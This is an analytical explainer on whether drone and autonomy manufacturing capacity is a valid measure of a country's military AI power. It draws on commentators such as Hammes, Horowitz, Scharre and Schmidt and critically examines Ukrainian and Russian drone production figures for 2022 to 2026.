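# Drone and autonomy manufacturing capacity as an indicator of military AI power

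## What does it mean to measure military AI power by drone production?

Military AI power is a country's ability to use artificial intelligence to achieve military results, whether by steering weapons, finding targets, planning operations or keeping an army supplied. Nobody can measure it directly, so analysts look for countable indicators, usually the quality of a country's best AI models and the number of AI chips in its data centres. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they have increasingly also considered how many cheap, partly autonomous drones a country can build and how quickly it can replace the ones it loses.

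These measures rank countries very differently. The United States is home to the leading AI companies, but Paul Scharre (2026), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noted in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future* that the US Army was acquiring 50,000 drones while Ukraine was producing four million a year. China, whose company DJI dominates the market for small commercial drones, does well on either kind of measure. Anyone who measures military AI power by drone production has to either conclude that Ukraine is far stronger than the United States or explain what exactly drone production measures.

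### Drones, autonomy and general AI

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft but sometimes a land or sea vehicle. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging weapons in the Biden Pentagon, complained to Jordan Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that people now apply the word to cruise missiles, surveillance aircraft, aircraft that launch munitions, and loitering munitions, which circle until a target appears.

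Most of the discussion is about two kinds of drone. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, short-range machine that a pilot flies through its onboard camera, usually straight into the target. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes autonomy software for such drones, gives a price of 400 to 500 dollars in commentator Noah Smith's May 2026 Noahpinion essay, *All non-drone militaries are obsolete*. The second kind is the long-range one-way attack drone, which also destroys itself on its target but carries a bigger warhead and flies hundreds of kilometres or more. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026), give it a range of roughly 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres and a price of about 35,000 dollars.

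The category also includes surveillance drones, drones that relay radio signals, cheap interceptors that hunt other drones, explosive boats and armed ground robots. The most expensive systems are uncrewed jets that accompany fighters. *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (T. X. Hammes, 2025) prices these jets at 25 to 30 million dollars each. One such jet and one FPV drone each add one to a national total, though the jet costs at least 50,000 times as much. Most of the argument concerns cheap drones, which soldiers call attritable because a commander can accept losing many.

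Autonomy is a machine's ability to do part of its task without a person steering it, and it comes in degrees. At the lowest level, a pilot steers the drone for the whole flight. At the next, the drone follows set waypoints or flies home when it loses its radio link. According to Scharre, most drones in mid-2026 had no more autonomy than this. More autonomous drones have terminal guidance, onboard software that steers them over the last stretch to the target. Many Ukrainian drones have it for the final several hundred metres, so they can finish an attack after electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radio and satellite signals) has cut off the pilot. Some long-range drones also navigate without GPS by matching camera images to stored satellite pictures. Scharre treats drones that search a wide area and attack targets on their own, and swarms that coordinate among themselves, as future developments.

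All of this is narrow AI, which Horowitz described in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) as "systems designed to do deliberately constrained tasks". General AI can do many kinds of intellectual work, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They need a great deal of processing power (compute), most of it from AI chips in data centres. Armed forces also use frontier models, mostly far from the drone itself. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which pools intelligence for analysts, contains large language models, and according to Scharre, the US military used AI to rank targets and plan strikes in its 2026 operations against Iran. A drone count bears directly on narrow AI but at best indirectly on general AI.

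### What a production figure can refer to

Manufacturing capacity is the number of units an industry could make in a period if it had all the money and supplies it needed. Output is the number it actually makes. Deliveries are the units that reach the armed forces, and stock is the number they hold at a given moment. Published figures often mix these measures together, along with targets, which are only what someone hopes to make.

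Figures for the same weapon can differ enormously depending on whether they count stock, orders or deliveries. The Tomahawk cruise missile, which has better records than drones do, is an example. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Iran's Drone Advantage*, in March 2026, that the United States had reportedly fired about 400 Tomahawks in the war with Iran, about a tenth of its inventory. That implies an original stock of about 4,000. The Pentagon had raised its order for the year from 350 to 1,000, but it was receiving about 100 a year. The original stock was therefore about forty times annual deliveries.

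Whether stock or production rate matters more depends on how long the war lasts. If a force starts with S weapons, uses u a day and receives d a day, it runs out after S / (u − d) days when u is greater than d, and otherwise never does. The 400 Tomahawks were used in about ten days, or 40 a day, while new ones arrived at a rate of roughly one every four days. At that pace the remaining 3,600 would last three months, and new production would extend this by less than a day. A force in a short war therefore relies almost entirely on its stock, but in a war of several years the initial stock runs out and each side can fire only what its factories deliver.

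Capacity is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody observes it. *Factories First* (2025), by the entrepreneur Martin Feldmann and MIT's Gene Keselman, estimates that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and then make one billion armed drones annually, using less than 1 percent of the country's assembly capacity and less than 5 percent of its battery output. Azhnyuk told Smith that China could make four billion. Both figures are rough estimates of what is possible on paper. Feldmann and Keselman put the batteries for a billion drones at about 0.25 terawatt-hours, so their "less than 5 percent" assumes that China makes more than five terawatt-hours of batteries a year, a figure they do not give. Even if the lower estimate is ten times too high, China's potential output would still be 25 times Ukraine's four million. But China would have to retool first, and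 it may not have enough time to do so before it needs the drones.

### When a count is a valid indicator

A valid indicator must mean the same thing in every country, and it must rise and fall with what it measures, for the right reason. Drone production has trouble meeting the first requirement because "drone" covers both 500-dollar quadcopters and multimillion-dollar jets, and it has more trouble meeting the second.

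Drone production figures don't capture how much AI improves each drone's chance of hitting its target. Suppose two countries each build 1,000 FPV drones, but only one country's drones have terminal guidance, AI software that steers the drone over the last stretch of flight. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider that an average Ukrainian FPV pilot hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, and a member of an elite unit up to 70 or 75 percent. With terminal guidance, the rate rises above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. These rates come from operators and companies speaking to a journalist, so they probably overstate how well the technology works. If they are accurate, the country without the software gets 150 to 200 hits from its average pilots, while the other gets more than 800, four or five times as many from the same number of drones.

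Cost per hit would capture the effect of guidance. At 500 dollars a drone, each hit costs between 2,500 and 3,300 dollars without guidance and about 625 dollars with it, excluding the price of the extra electronics. *Constraint Breeds Lethality Three Models of Military AI Adoption*, an article from the US Army War College's press, recommends basing procurement decisions on cost per effect. It criticises American buyers for favouring accuracy and reliability over cost per effect, the time it takes to field an improved version, and production tempo.

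Estimates of capacity have the same defect to a greater degree. Feldmann and Keselman base theirs on plastics, motors, batteries, circuit boards, cameras and assembly lines, and treat software separately, as something a country should pair with its production. China would score just as high on this list if it had no AI industry. The list measures the ability to make consumer electronics and cars, which may well matter enormously in a war, but whether that ability should be called AI power is a separate question.

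Something can also be part of a military's strength without being a good measure of it. An air force cannot fly without fuel, but nobody ranks air forces by how much fuel they have. Much of the disagreement about drones depends on this distinction.

### The argument from cheap precision to factories

The case for watching drone factories goes roughly like this:

1. Precision has become cheap.
2. The AI that a drone needs is small, and it spreads fast.
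3. Factories and supply chains spread slowly.
4. Long wars consume weapons in bulk.
5. So, among countries that can all get accurate weapons and the software for them, the capacity to produce separates the strong from the weak.

Different writers developed parts of this argument, and Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the US National Defense University, has worked on them the longest. Hammes (2016), in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, argues that even massive spending on a mature technology buys only incremental improvement, so many small, smart weapons may overwhelm a few superb ones. Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, describes a University of Virginia team that printed a drone in a day in 2014, added a motor, two batteries and an Android phone, and produced an autonomous aircraft with a range of about 30 miles for 800 dollars.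 Hammes estimated that a factory with 1,000 fast 3D printers could make 100,000 drone bodies a day. Drones did arrive in the millions, but technology from the hobby market contributed more to this than large 3D-printing factories did.

Horowitz calls the result precise mass. For decades armed forces had to choose between firing many inaccurate weapons and firing a few accurate, expensive ones, and the United States chose accuracy and let its forces shrink. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he told James Lindsay that three developments have removed the need to choose: AI and autonomy, commercial manufacturing, and the spread of precision guidance, which is about fifty years old. Essentially any country can now carry out precision strikes of some sort, and so can a militant group like the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis' drones, which Horowitz called "flying lawnmowers", cost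 20,000 to 50,000 dollars each, and the US Navy shot them down with missiles that cost two million dollars each. The cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost to stop a weapon divided by the attacker's cost for that weapon, was therefore between 40 and 100.

Perhaps the best-supported step in the argument is that the necessary AI is modest. In 2020 Hammes listed only two things an autonomous attack drone needed AI to do, navigate without GPS and identify the target. Hammes could already cite a quadcopter that flew itself with a smartphone and seven commercial drones that could recognise and follow a person. "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons," Horowitz told Lindsay. Whole designs also spread quickly. The US military studied captured Shaheds, and a small company in Arizona built an improved copy called LUCAS, which went from concept to operational readiness in about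 18 months. *Iran's Drone Advantage* compares this with an average of six years for an American weapons purchase.

But LUCAS is evidence against the claim that factories spread slowly, since a small firm copied the Shahed in a year and a half. Horowitz and Kahn think that the United States could reach something like Russia's target of 1,000 such drones a day within months, given the right policy and money. They propose handing one design to many manufacturers, as Roosevelt's government did with a standard cargo ship in the Second World War. The claim is easier to defend for parts. Smith points out in Noahpinion that drones run on lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth electric motors, that China makes almost all of both, and that its electric-car and electronics industries keep those factories busy in peacetime. A rival whose only customer is its own army cannot easily match that. Feldmann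 and Keselman are optimistic about American industry, but still expect it to need a year to set up a line for a million drones annually and five years to reach 100 million. So assembly can spread quickly, but the production of batteries, motors and circuit boards cannot do so without a good deal of state money.

The argument can lead to two conclusions about who gains power. If cheap precision matters most, power spreads out. Hammes makes this claim in his 2016 title, and Scharre writes that drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups "punch above their weight". If slow-growing supply chains matter most, power concentrates in whichever country owns them, and Smith concludes that China could outbuild every other country on Earth combined. Both can be true at different scales. A few thousand drones are enough for the Houthis to menace shipping, while a war between great powers might use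 up millions. Production capacity separates stronger from weaker powers only in that larger kind of war, so the Houthis are the wrong example to cite as evidence for it.

The remaining claim is about long wars. Hammes argues that since 1750 wars between healthy major powers have ended in economic exhaustion, from the Seven Years War to the Second World War, and that both sides in Ukraine now seem to be trying to exhaust each other. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the point with production figures in an interview with Nathan Gardels in *AI & Drones*. He said that Russia aims to produce 1,000 Shaheds a day, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptors in all of the previous year. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a target against actual output and Patriots are far from the only way to bring down a Shahed. Schmidt also has a stake in the subject,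 having founded ventures that develop drones for Ukraine. Still, the gap is large enough to remain after considerable adjustment for these problems.

In a war that ends early, the weapons stockpiled at the start would matter more than production capacity. Hammes himself cites wargames in which American forces run out of munitions after as little as eight days of fighting China. Whether cheap drones win wars at all is a separate dispute, and the 2026 war with Iran has provided new evidence for both sides.

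### Three conclusions that people draw

Writers who accept most of these premises draw different conclusions from them. The most modest is that drone capacity is one component of military AI power. A stronger one is that it is the best available measure of that power. The strongest is that it matters more than frontier models do. The second conclusion is about measurement and the third is about importance, so neither implies the other. Drone capacity could matter more than frontier models but be too hard to observe to make a good measure. It could also be the better measure despite mattering less, if rivals' models were so similar that comparing them revealed nothing.

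The component claim also requires that some of the drones' military worth comes from AI on board. Without that premise, the argument shows only that drone factories are a source of military power, as shell factories are. A drone that a pilot steers by hand through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, adds to a country's strength but hardly at all to its AI strength. With the premise, the claim is easy to accept, and all five writers here can accept it. Scharre wants defence planners to include low-cost drones in their force totals, because leaving them out understates what a military can do. Hammes would shift American money from large crewed platforms to weapons that factories can mass-produce, though he notes that drone units are "only one element of the combat teams" in Ukraine. Horowitz favours what he calls a high-low mix, which combines a small number of systems such as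 submarines and bombers with very large numbers of cheap ones. *A New Arsenal for A New Era* (2025), a National Defense University paper, likewise treats cheap, numerous systems and expensive, capable ones as complements.

Anyone who claims that drone production is the best measure of military AI power must show that no other available count (of chips, AI models, trained operators, or software in daily use) better distinguishes strong countries from weak ones. One reasonable argument is that something all rivals have equally cannot explain why one of them is stronger. If AI models are nearly equal across the great powers, the difference must lie in something else, such as factories.

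Scharre accepts the first half of this reasoning but reaches a different conclusion. He describes the United States and China as essentially at parity in AI, with Chinese models only a few months behind, and expects armed forces and non-state groups everywhere to get comparable tools. But he identifies compute as the scarce resource, because a military needs it to run AI at scale, and likens it to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. He calls counts of ships and aircraft "industrial-age metrics". Adding drones to them would be an improvement, but he considers measures of sensors, computers, networks and algorithms "far more important". He suggests that the Pentagon track the computing power on its networks and how much of it is in use, the number of active users, the volume of text its AI models process and the data available to them. His point about drones levelling the field therefore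 doesn't support ranking countries by drone output, which he opposes.

Horowitz does not support the claim that drone production is the best measure either. He told Lindsay that organisational capital, an armed force's ability to change how it works in time to use a new technology well, decides the outcome of these periods of change. Prussia beat France in 1870 with the railway, the rifle and the telegraph, none of which Germans had invented. The same reasoning applies to counting factories or models, since a country may have plenty of either and use them badly.

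Schmidt has come closer to measuring military power by drones. *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (Schmidt, 2025), written with a co-author, observed that two years earlier people had judged a Ukrainian brigade mostly by its Western tanks and artillery. By 2025, according to the paper, a unit's power depended on how many skilled drone operators it had and on its ability to deploy drones at scale. This claim concerns brigades in one war, though, and half of it is about people. In June 2026, Schmidt told Gardels that the right unit of analysis "isn't the drone or the missile or the launcher" but the whole system that lets an army see, decide, strike and update faster than its enemy. He wants more industrial capacity because that system needs cheap weapons in quantity, but he never proposes using that capacity to measure the system.

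The claim that drones matter more than frontier models needs the most evidence. Its defenders have to show that, over some stated period, a lead in drone capacity adds more military power than a lead in frontier AI. They also have to rule out that a lead in frontier AI would produce a lead in drone capacity or cancel out a rival's. Horowitz told Schneider that very advanced AI might produce better batteries and so finally make laser weapons practical. Lasers could make a large drone fleet less useful.

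Smith cannot be counted among those who rank drones above frontier AI, although he is the obvious candidate. In Noahpinion, he calls the drone "the supreme weapon of the modern battlefield" and declares every military that does not centre on drones obsolete. His reason is cost, since a 400-dollar FPV drone competes with an artillery shell that Azhnyuk prices at 4,000 dollars. The essay relies heavily on Azhnyuk, who sells software for such drones. But Smith is comparing drones with tanks, artillery, bombers and infantry, not with frontier models. Two months earlier, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he expected AI agents to soon become "one of the most powerful weapons ever created, if not the most powerful".

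The other sources can't support the strongest claim either, that drone capacity matters more than frontier models. Hammes does not compare the two, and he gives AI-assisted command systems a good share of the credit for Ukraine's lethality. Schmidt worries that AI will get better at finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, which would undermine nuclear deterrence in a way that quadcopters can't, however many are built. Horowitz said that AI could change warfare more than precise mass has. His line about ChatGPT, which sounds like an endorsement when quoted alone, comes from the same answer and is about what an army needs to launch accurate weapons now. He expects general AI to have larger effects later, partly by changing the economies that pay for armies. On that view, drone capacity might well matter more than frontier models in 2026 and less a few years later, so the strongest claim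 means little unless it specifies a date.

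## How many drones do Ukraine and Russia make, and what do the figures count?

Ukraine made a few hundred drones in 2022 and expects to make about 7 million in 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. This growth helps explain why people began to treat drone production as a measure of military power. But the published figures count different things, and nearly all of them, for Russia as well as Ukraine, come from Ukrainian officials. These officials know their own factories best, and Ukrainian intelligence probably knows more about Russia's than anyone else who publishes figures. They are also asking allies for money, which gives them a reason to present both industries as large.

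### Ukraine's figures from 2022 to 2026

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts Ukraine's output at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. The 7 million in its title is a plan that deputy defence minister Serhiy Boev announced at a NATO conference. *Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, also gives 2.2 million for 2024, and in October 2025 it projected more than 4.5 million for that year. The matching 2024 figures are weak confirmation, because both probably come from Ukrainian government statements.

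In 2024 the Ukrainian government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones, about 600,000 fewer than the industry made. OSW describes how volunteer fundraising and home workshops equipped many front-line units at the time, and these probably account for much of the gap. Deliveries can differ from both contracts and output because they can include imports. Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024, and any that reached units count as deliveries but not as Ukrainian output.

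According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), more than 160 companies had the combined capacity to make over 8 million FPV drones a year as of January 2026. The council does not explain what funding, staffing or supply of parts it assumed.

President Volodymyr Zelensky has given the highest figure. In June he said that Ukraine was due to make about 10 million drones over the year and could double that (Kostenko, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). By July he was saying that Ukraine now made 10 million a year and aimed for 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

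Four months later the *Wall Street Journal* still expected 7 million for 2026, which is the safer number for output. Zelensky may have been quoting capacity, since 10 million for all types would fit reasonably well with the council's 8 million for FPVs. He is less likely to have meant the annual rate that factories had reached by July, because the June statement was about the whole year. Half a year at that rate would also yield 5 million drones, so a total of 7 million would leave only 2 million for the first half. That was the pace of 2025, so output would have had to more than double almost overnight.

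It isn't clear how many of the 7 million are FPVs. Boev was speaking of military drones in general, but Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (2026) gives 6 to 7 million as the expected number for FPVs alone. OSW had projected just over 2 million FPVs for 2025, less than half of that year's total. If all these figures were right, FPV output would have tripled in a year while output of every other kind of drone fell sharply. Someone more likely used "FPV" and "drone" interchangeably.

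| Year | Ukrainian drones | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A few hundred | Output | Meduza |
| 2023 | 800,000 | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | Output | OSW |
| 2024 | 1.6 million | State contracts | OSW |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| 2026 | Over 8 million, FPVs only | Capacity in January | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
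| 2026 | About 7 million | Expected output | Meduza |
| 2026 | 10 million | Output, according to Zelensky | Struck-Feshchenko |

The table has no row for deliveries because the defence ministry's 2026 announcements gave them as multiples of the previous year's total, not as numbers of drones.

Ukraine's figure for long-range drones is also ambiguous. On 28 August 2026 Zelensky said the goal was 1,000 drones a day for long-range strikes on Russia and that "we're averaging 300". Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) treats this as a launch rate in its headline and as a production rate in its first sentence, and Zelensky's words fit either. The French analyst Clément Molin had worked through Russian and Ukrainian military statements in April and found an average of 237 launches a day, which is close enough to 300 that Zelensky could have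 meant launches. Ukraine could launch more or fewer drones than it makes for a while by drawing on or adding to a stockpile, but the difference shrinks over many months because it can't keep launching more than it makes or receives.

### How a rise in deliveries became a rise in production

In October 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry announced that its procurement agency was buying far more drones than the year before. Powers (2026) reported this in the *Kyiv Independent* under the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, which contains three mistakes.

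The ministry was not describing production. RBC-Ukraine's *Міноборони у рази збільшило поставки дронів Силам оборони* (2026) sets out the announcement in more detail, and the figures concern contracts and deliveries:

- The agency contracted for 300 percent more drones in 2026 than in the whole of 2025.
- In recent months it contracted for about 5.5 times as many drones of all types as in the same months of 2025.
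- Its FPV contracts for 2026 were already 54 percent above the total for 2025.
- FPV deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times.

So the 3.7 applies only to FPVs, as it does in Bagnet's *ДОТ законтрактував на 300% більше дронів, ніж за весь 2025 рік* (2026). Growth to 3.7 times the original size is an increase of 270 percent, not 370.

A 370 percent rise does not fit the annual totals. Starting from 4 million drones in 2025, it would bring output to 18.8 million in 2026. Even growth to 3.7 times the 2025 total would mean 14.8 million, and Zelensky's highest figure is 10 million.

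Deliveries through the agency can grow much faster than production. If the state began buying brigades the same drone models that volunteers had been giving them, the agency's deliveries would rise even if factories made no more drones. Contracts are an even worse measure of production, because a supplier may deliver months later or not at all. Bagnet notes that at the end of 2025 the agency had about 46 billion hryvnias in overdue receivables on weapons contracts of all kinds, mostly from state-owned intermediaries.

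The ministry's percentages are also hard to reconcile with each other. If total orders quadrupled while FPV orders grew by 54 percent, FPVs would make up at most 38.5 percent of the 2026 orders, even if every drone the agency ordered in 2025 was an FPV. That share seems too low for an industry that supposedly makes 6 to 7 million FPVs a year. One of the percentages may measure spending rather than the number of drones, or the ministry may have written "300 percent more" when it meant three times as many. The announcement is good evidence that Ukraine was buying many more drones, but without the underlying numbers it gives little indication of how many more Ukraine was making.

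### Russia's output by type

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in May 2026 that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million drone warheads that year. *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026) attributes these figures to Ukrainian military intelligence. A month earlier, the General Staff had put the plan at more than 7 million FPVs, 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026), which implies that Russia made about 4 million in 2025. On these numbers the two countries are close to level, but the 7.3 million figure is Ukraine's account of a Russian plan, and Russia may not meet it.

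Neither estimate separates fibre-optic FPVs from those that use radio. Russia first fielded fibre-optic FPVs in the summer of 2024 and had them in mass use by early 2025, according to OSW. They cost more, need a bigger battery and carry less explosive than ordinary FPVs, so their share of the total matters, but no good public figure for it exists.

Estimates of long-range drone output are more frequent and vary more. In January 2026 Syrskyi said Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day "of different kinds" and planned to reach 1,000 (Reuters, *Ukraine's top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production*, 2026). Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* gives a similar rate of more than 400 long-range drones a day and adds that Russian industry had filled 106 percent of the state's order for the year. By October, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, put output at 10,000 a month (NV,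 *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, 2026). That is about 330 a day, a third of the 1,000-a-day target that Schmidt compared with Patriot production. Either output fell during 2026 or, more likely, Syrskyi and HUR counted different types of drone. The October rate would come to 120,000 a year, which is consistent with Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026), which puts Russia's drone order for 2026 at more than 100,000.

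Within that total, Russia has been moving from piston engines to jets. Geran is Russia's name for the drones it developed from the Shahed. The Geran-2 is the propeller-driven version of the Shahed-136, while the Geran-4 and Geran-5 are faster and jet-powered. In August HUR said Russia was making about 3,000 of the two jet models a month and that their output had overtaken the Geran-2's, according to UNN's *Производство реактивных «шахедов» в рф превысило выпуск обычных «Гераней-2»* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives 2,000 a month for the same models and a stock of about 10,000 piston-engined strike drones. In late October Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, said Russia was making up to 3,000 Shaheds and about 700 Geran-5s a month, according to 24 Kanal's *Россия производит до 3 тысяч реактивных "Шахедов" в месяц* (2026).

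These estimates are of the same order of magnitude, but Schmidt has cited a much larger one of 80,000 Russian jet-powered drones by December. LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026) compared that figure with HUR data and open sources. At 3,000 a month, Russia would need more than two years to build that many.

Russia sends cheap lookalike decoys along with its attack drones to draw fire, and their number has to be estimated by subtraction. If Russia makes 3,000 jet-powered Gerans and fewer than 3,000 Geran-2s a month, those two types account for fewer than 6,000 of the 10,000 drones in HUR's monthly total. Most of the remaining 4,000 or more are probably decoys. This calculation is rough because it combines an August estimate with an October one and assumes that HUR counted decoys. If it is approximately right, 40 percent of Russia's long-range drones might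 have little or no warhead.

Russia's official targets look much smaller by comparison. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia's draft strategy for unmanned aviation foresees about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. Russia frames that strategy mostly in civilian terms, and CSIS describes the target as covering large drones. Taking 130,000 as Russia's national total would understate it by a factor of more than 50.

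### How Ukraine buys and redesigns drones

Many small companies make Ukraine's drones. OSW counts 41 new aircraft manufacturers in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and another 107 in the first four months of 2025, nearly all of them drone companies. Many drones came from makeshift home workshops. With production this dispersed, no single air strike can destroy much of the industry, and a workshop can tailor drones to the unit that asked for them. But the drone branch of the Ukrainian armed forces ended up with more than 250 models, which differ in operation and build quality.

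The state first tried to regulate purchases by requiring suppliers, from December 2024, to obtain certificates and expert approval for each model. According to OSW, this slowed purchases and gave officials new openings for corruption. In June 2025 the defence ministry introduced DOT-Chain Defence, a platform similar to an online shop, which let brigades in important sectors order FPVs directly from approved suppliers, at first only a dozen or so. Units now choose equipment there with their own share of the budget, while the procurement agency signs the contracts, pays the suppliers and arranges transport. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) puts the average delivery time at nine days. That figure covers only items already in stock, so it reflects the platform's efficiency more than the speed of production.

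Since March 2026 the ministry has also used combat records to decide what it buys centrally. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Five digital systems supply data on strikes and orders, from which the ministry ranks drone models by how they perform in combat.
2. The General Staff combines the ranking with requests from units and draws up a list of models and quantities.
3. The procurement agency signs contracts for the drones on the list.

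One of the five systems, ePoints, rewards successful strikes with points that units can spend on equipment (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes*). A manufacturer whose drones miss should therefore lose orders fairly quickly. The ministry adopted the data-based method partly to leave officials less room for favouritism, following recommendations from Ukraine's anti-corruption agency (NACP, 2026). A ranking based on recorded strikes may undervalue drones that scout or carry supplies. The ministry is also piloting a guaranteed monthly minimum, covering reconnaissance and bomber drones as well as FPVs, for units holding the front.

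Small companies that talk to soldiers can redesign quickly. Meduza describes startups that develop a product, test it at the front and change it to suit the army. But developers can also abandon a good idea too early, as they did with fibre-optic drones. Ukrainian forces had early models in 2023, OSW reports, but developers dropped them in favour of drones with AI guidance, which seemed a better answer to jamming. Russia adopted the fibre-optic design, and its drones helped push Ukrainian troops out of the Kursk region in early 2025. Ukraine tested its own in March 2025 and delivered the first ones to its forces in April, within months of Russia's mass use of them. By 2026 the ministry was adjusting the value of contracts so that suppliers could keep delivering fibre-optic drones as the price of optical fibre rose.

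CSIS describes a recurring pattern in Russia, in which engineers and volunteers build drones in garage-like workshops, units try them in combat, and the state finances and standardises the designs that work, such as the Molniya. Ukraine starts similarly but keeps many more competing designs in production. That might help Ukraine find good ideas but make it harder to mass-produce them, though neither country publishes the unit costs that would settle the matter.

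Rapid redesign also makes production figures harder to interpret. If jamming makes a radio-controlled model useless in some sectors within a few months, stockpiles of that model lose value, while a factory that can switch to a new model keeps its value. A country's annual total does not separate drones that suit current conditions at the front from those that have become outdated.

### Spare capacity and the shortage of money

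Ukrainian leaders often say that their factories could make many more drones with more funding. Capital.ua's *Зеленський* (2026) reports Zelensky's claim in November that Ukraine could make several times more drones than it had money for. There is demand for more, since OSW estimated in 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPVs a month but needed about 2,500.

The claim looks plausible for long-range drones. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine put capacity for long-range strike weapons at about $25 billion a year in January 2026. At Horowitz and Kahn's figure of $35,000 per Shahed, this would buy nearly 2,000 drones a day, six or seven times Zelensky's 300. Some of the $25 billion presumably covers missiles, which cost much more, so the real number would be smaller. The claim looks exaggerated for FPVs. If Ukraine makes 6 to 7 million of them and could make a little over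 8 million, its spare capacity is perhaps 1 or 2 million, unless capacity grew a great deal during the year.

Money is the most commonly cited limit on production, and part of the problem is how it reaches manufacturers. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), another summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report, says that more than 1,300 companies share the available funding, which holds back the most promising ones. Nico Woods, a former US Navy officer who has advised the Ukrainian government on defence production, partly blames purchasing by individual units, because commanders who can order equipment or accept donations independently keep small suppliers in business. This arrangement gives Ukraine fast feedback but also makes it harder for any one firm to grow. Timing is also a problem, since in October 2026, according to Powers, Ukraine had yet to use 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available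 to it by the end of the year.

But drone makers need workers and buildings as well as money to increase production. Meduza reports that many skilled workers have gone abroad or are fighting, and that landlords hesitate to rent to drone makers because Russia might bomb their buildings. People in the industry told the *Wall Street Journal* that growth could stall, which is hard to reconcile with the several-fold increase Zelensky described. Their account deserves more weight because they deal with these constraints daily, while Zelensky was appealing for foreign partners.

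Some firms have responded by moving production abroad. ReconCraft will build sea drones in Oregon, Ark Robotics makes ground robots in Estonia, and other Ukrainian companies are setting up drone production in Britain and Germany. This makes national totals harder to interpret. A drone that a Ukrainian company builds in Germany for the Ukrainian army might count as German output, as a Ukrainian delivery, or as both. It is also safer from Russian missiles than one made in Kharkiv, but the company needs the German government's permission to export it.

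### Why one total misleads

An FPV drone and a long-range drone have little in common as weapons.

| | FPV drone | Shahed-type drone | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 400 to 500 dollars | About 35,000 dollars | 70 to 90 |
| Range | 10 to 20 kilometres | 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres | 75 to 200 |
| Warhead | 1 to 2 kilograms | About 50 kilograms | 25 to 50 |

Typical values vary by model, and some Ukrainian long-range drones fly more than 2,000 kilometres, but no single ratio converts long-range drones into FPVs. A Shahed-type drone costs about as much as 80 FPVs, but its warhead weighs only as much as perhaps 35 FPV warheads. A ratio based on range hardly makes sense, because even a hundred FPVs launched from the front cannot reach a refinery 1,000 kilometres away. A long-range drone is a wasteful way to hit a single truck near the front, and it usually can't follow a moving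 one.

Interceptors also complicate the count because they add to Ukraine's total but are built to bring down Russian drones. A country that faced fewer attacks would need fewer of them. Ukraine's forces received twice as many interceptors in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Receive Twice as Many Interceptor Drones in 2026* (2026). The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, reports paying under 2,000 dollars for each of its interceptors.

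Ukraine's drone industry has grown far less in value than in units. OSW puts its sales at 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022 and 42.9 billion in 2024, a threefold increase, while the number of drones rose from a few hundred to 2.2 million. The 2022 sales figure may include some crewed aircraft, since Ukraine's official category covers both. The industry had also switched from small numbers of fairly expensive aircraft to millions of cheap ones. The 1.6 million drones that the state ordered in 2024 cost 114 billion hryvnias, or about 1,700 dollars each. That average doesn't reflect the mix of cheap and expensive drones, as it is almost four times the price of an FPV and a twentieth of the price of a Shahed.

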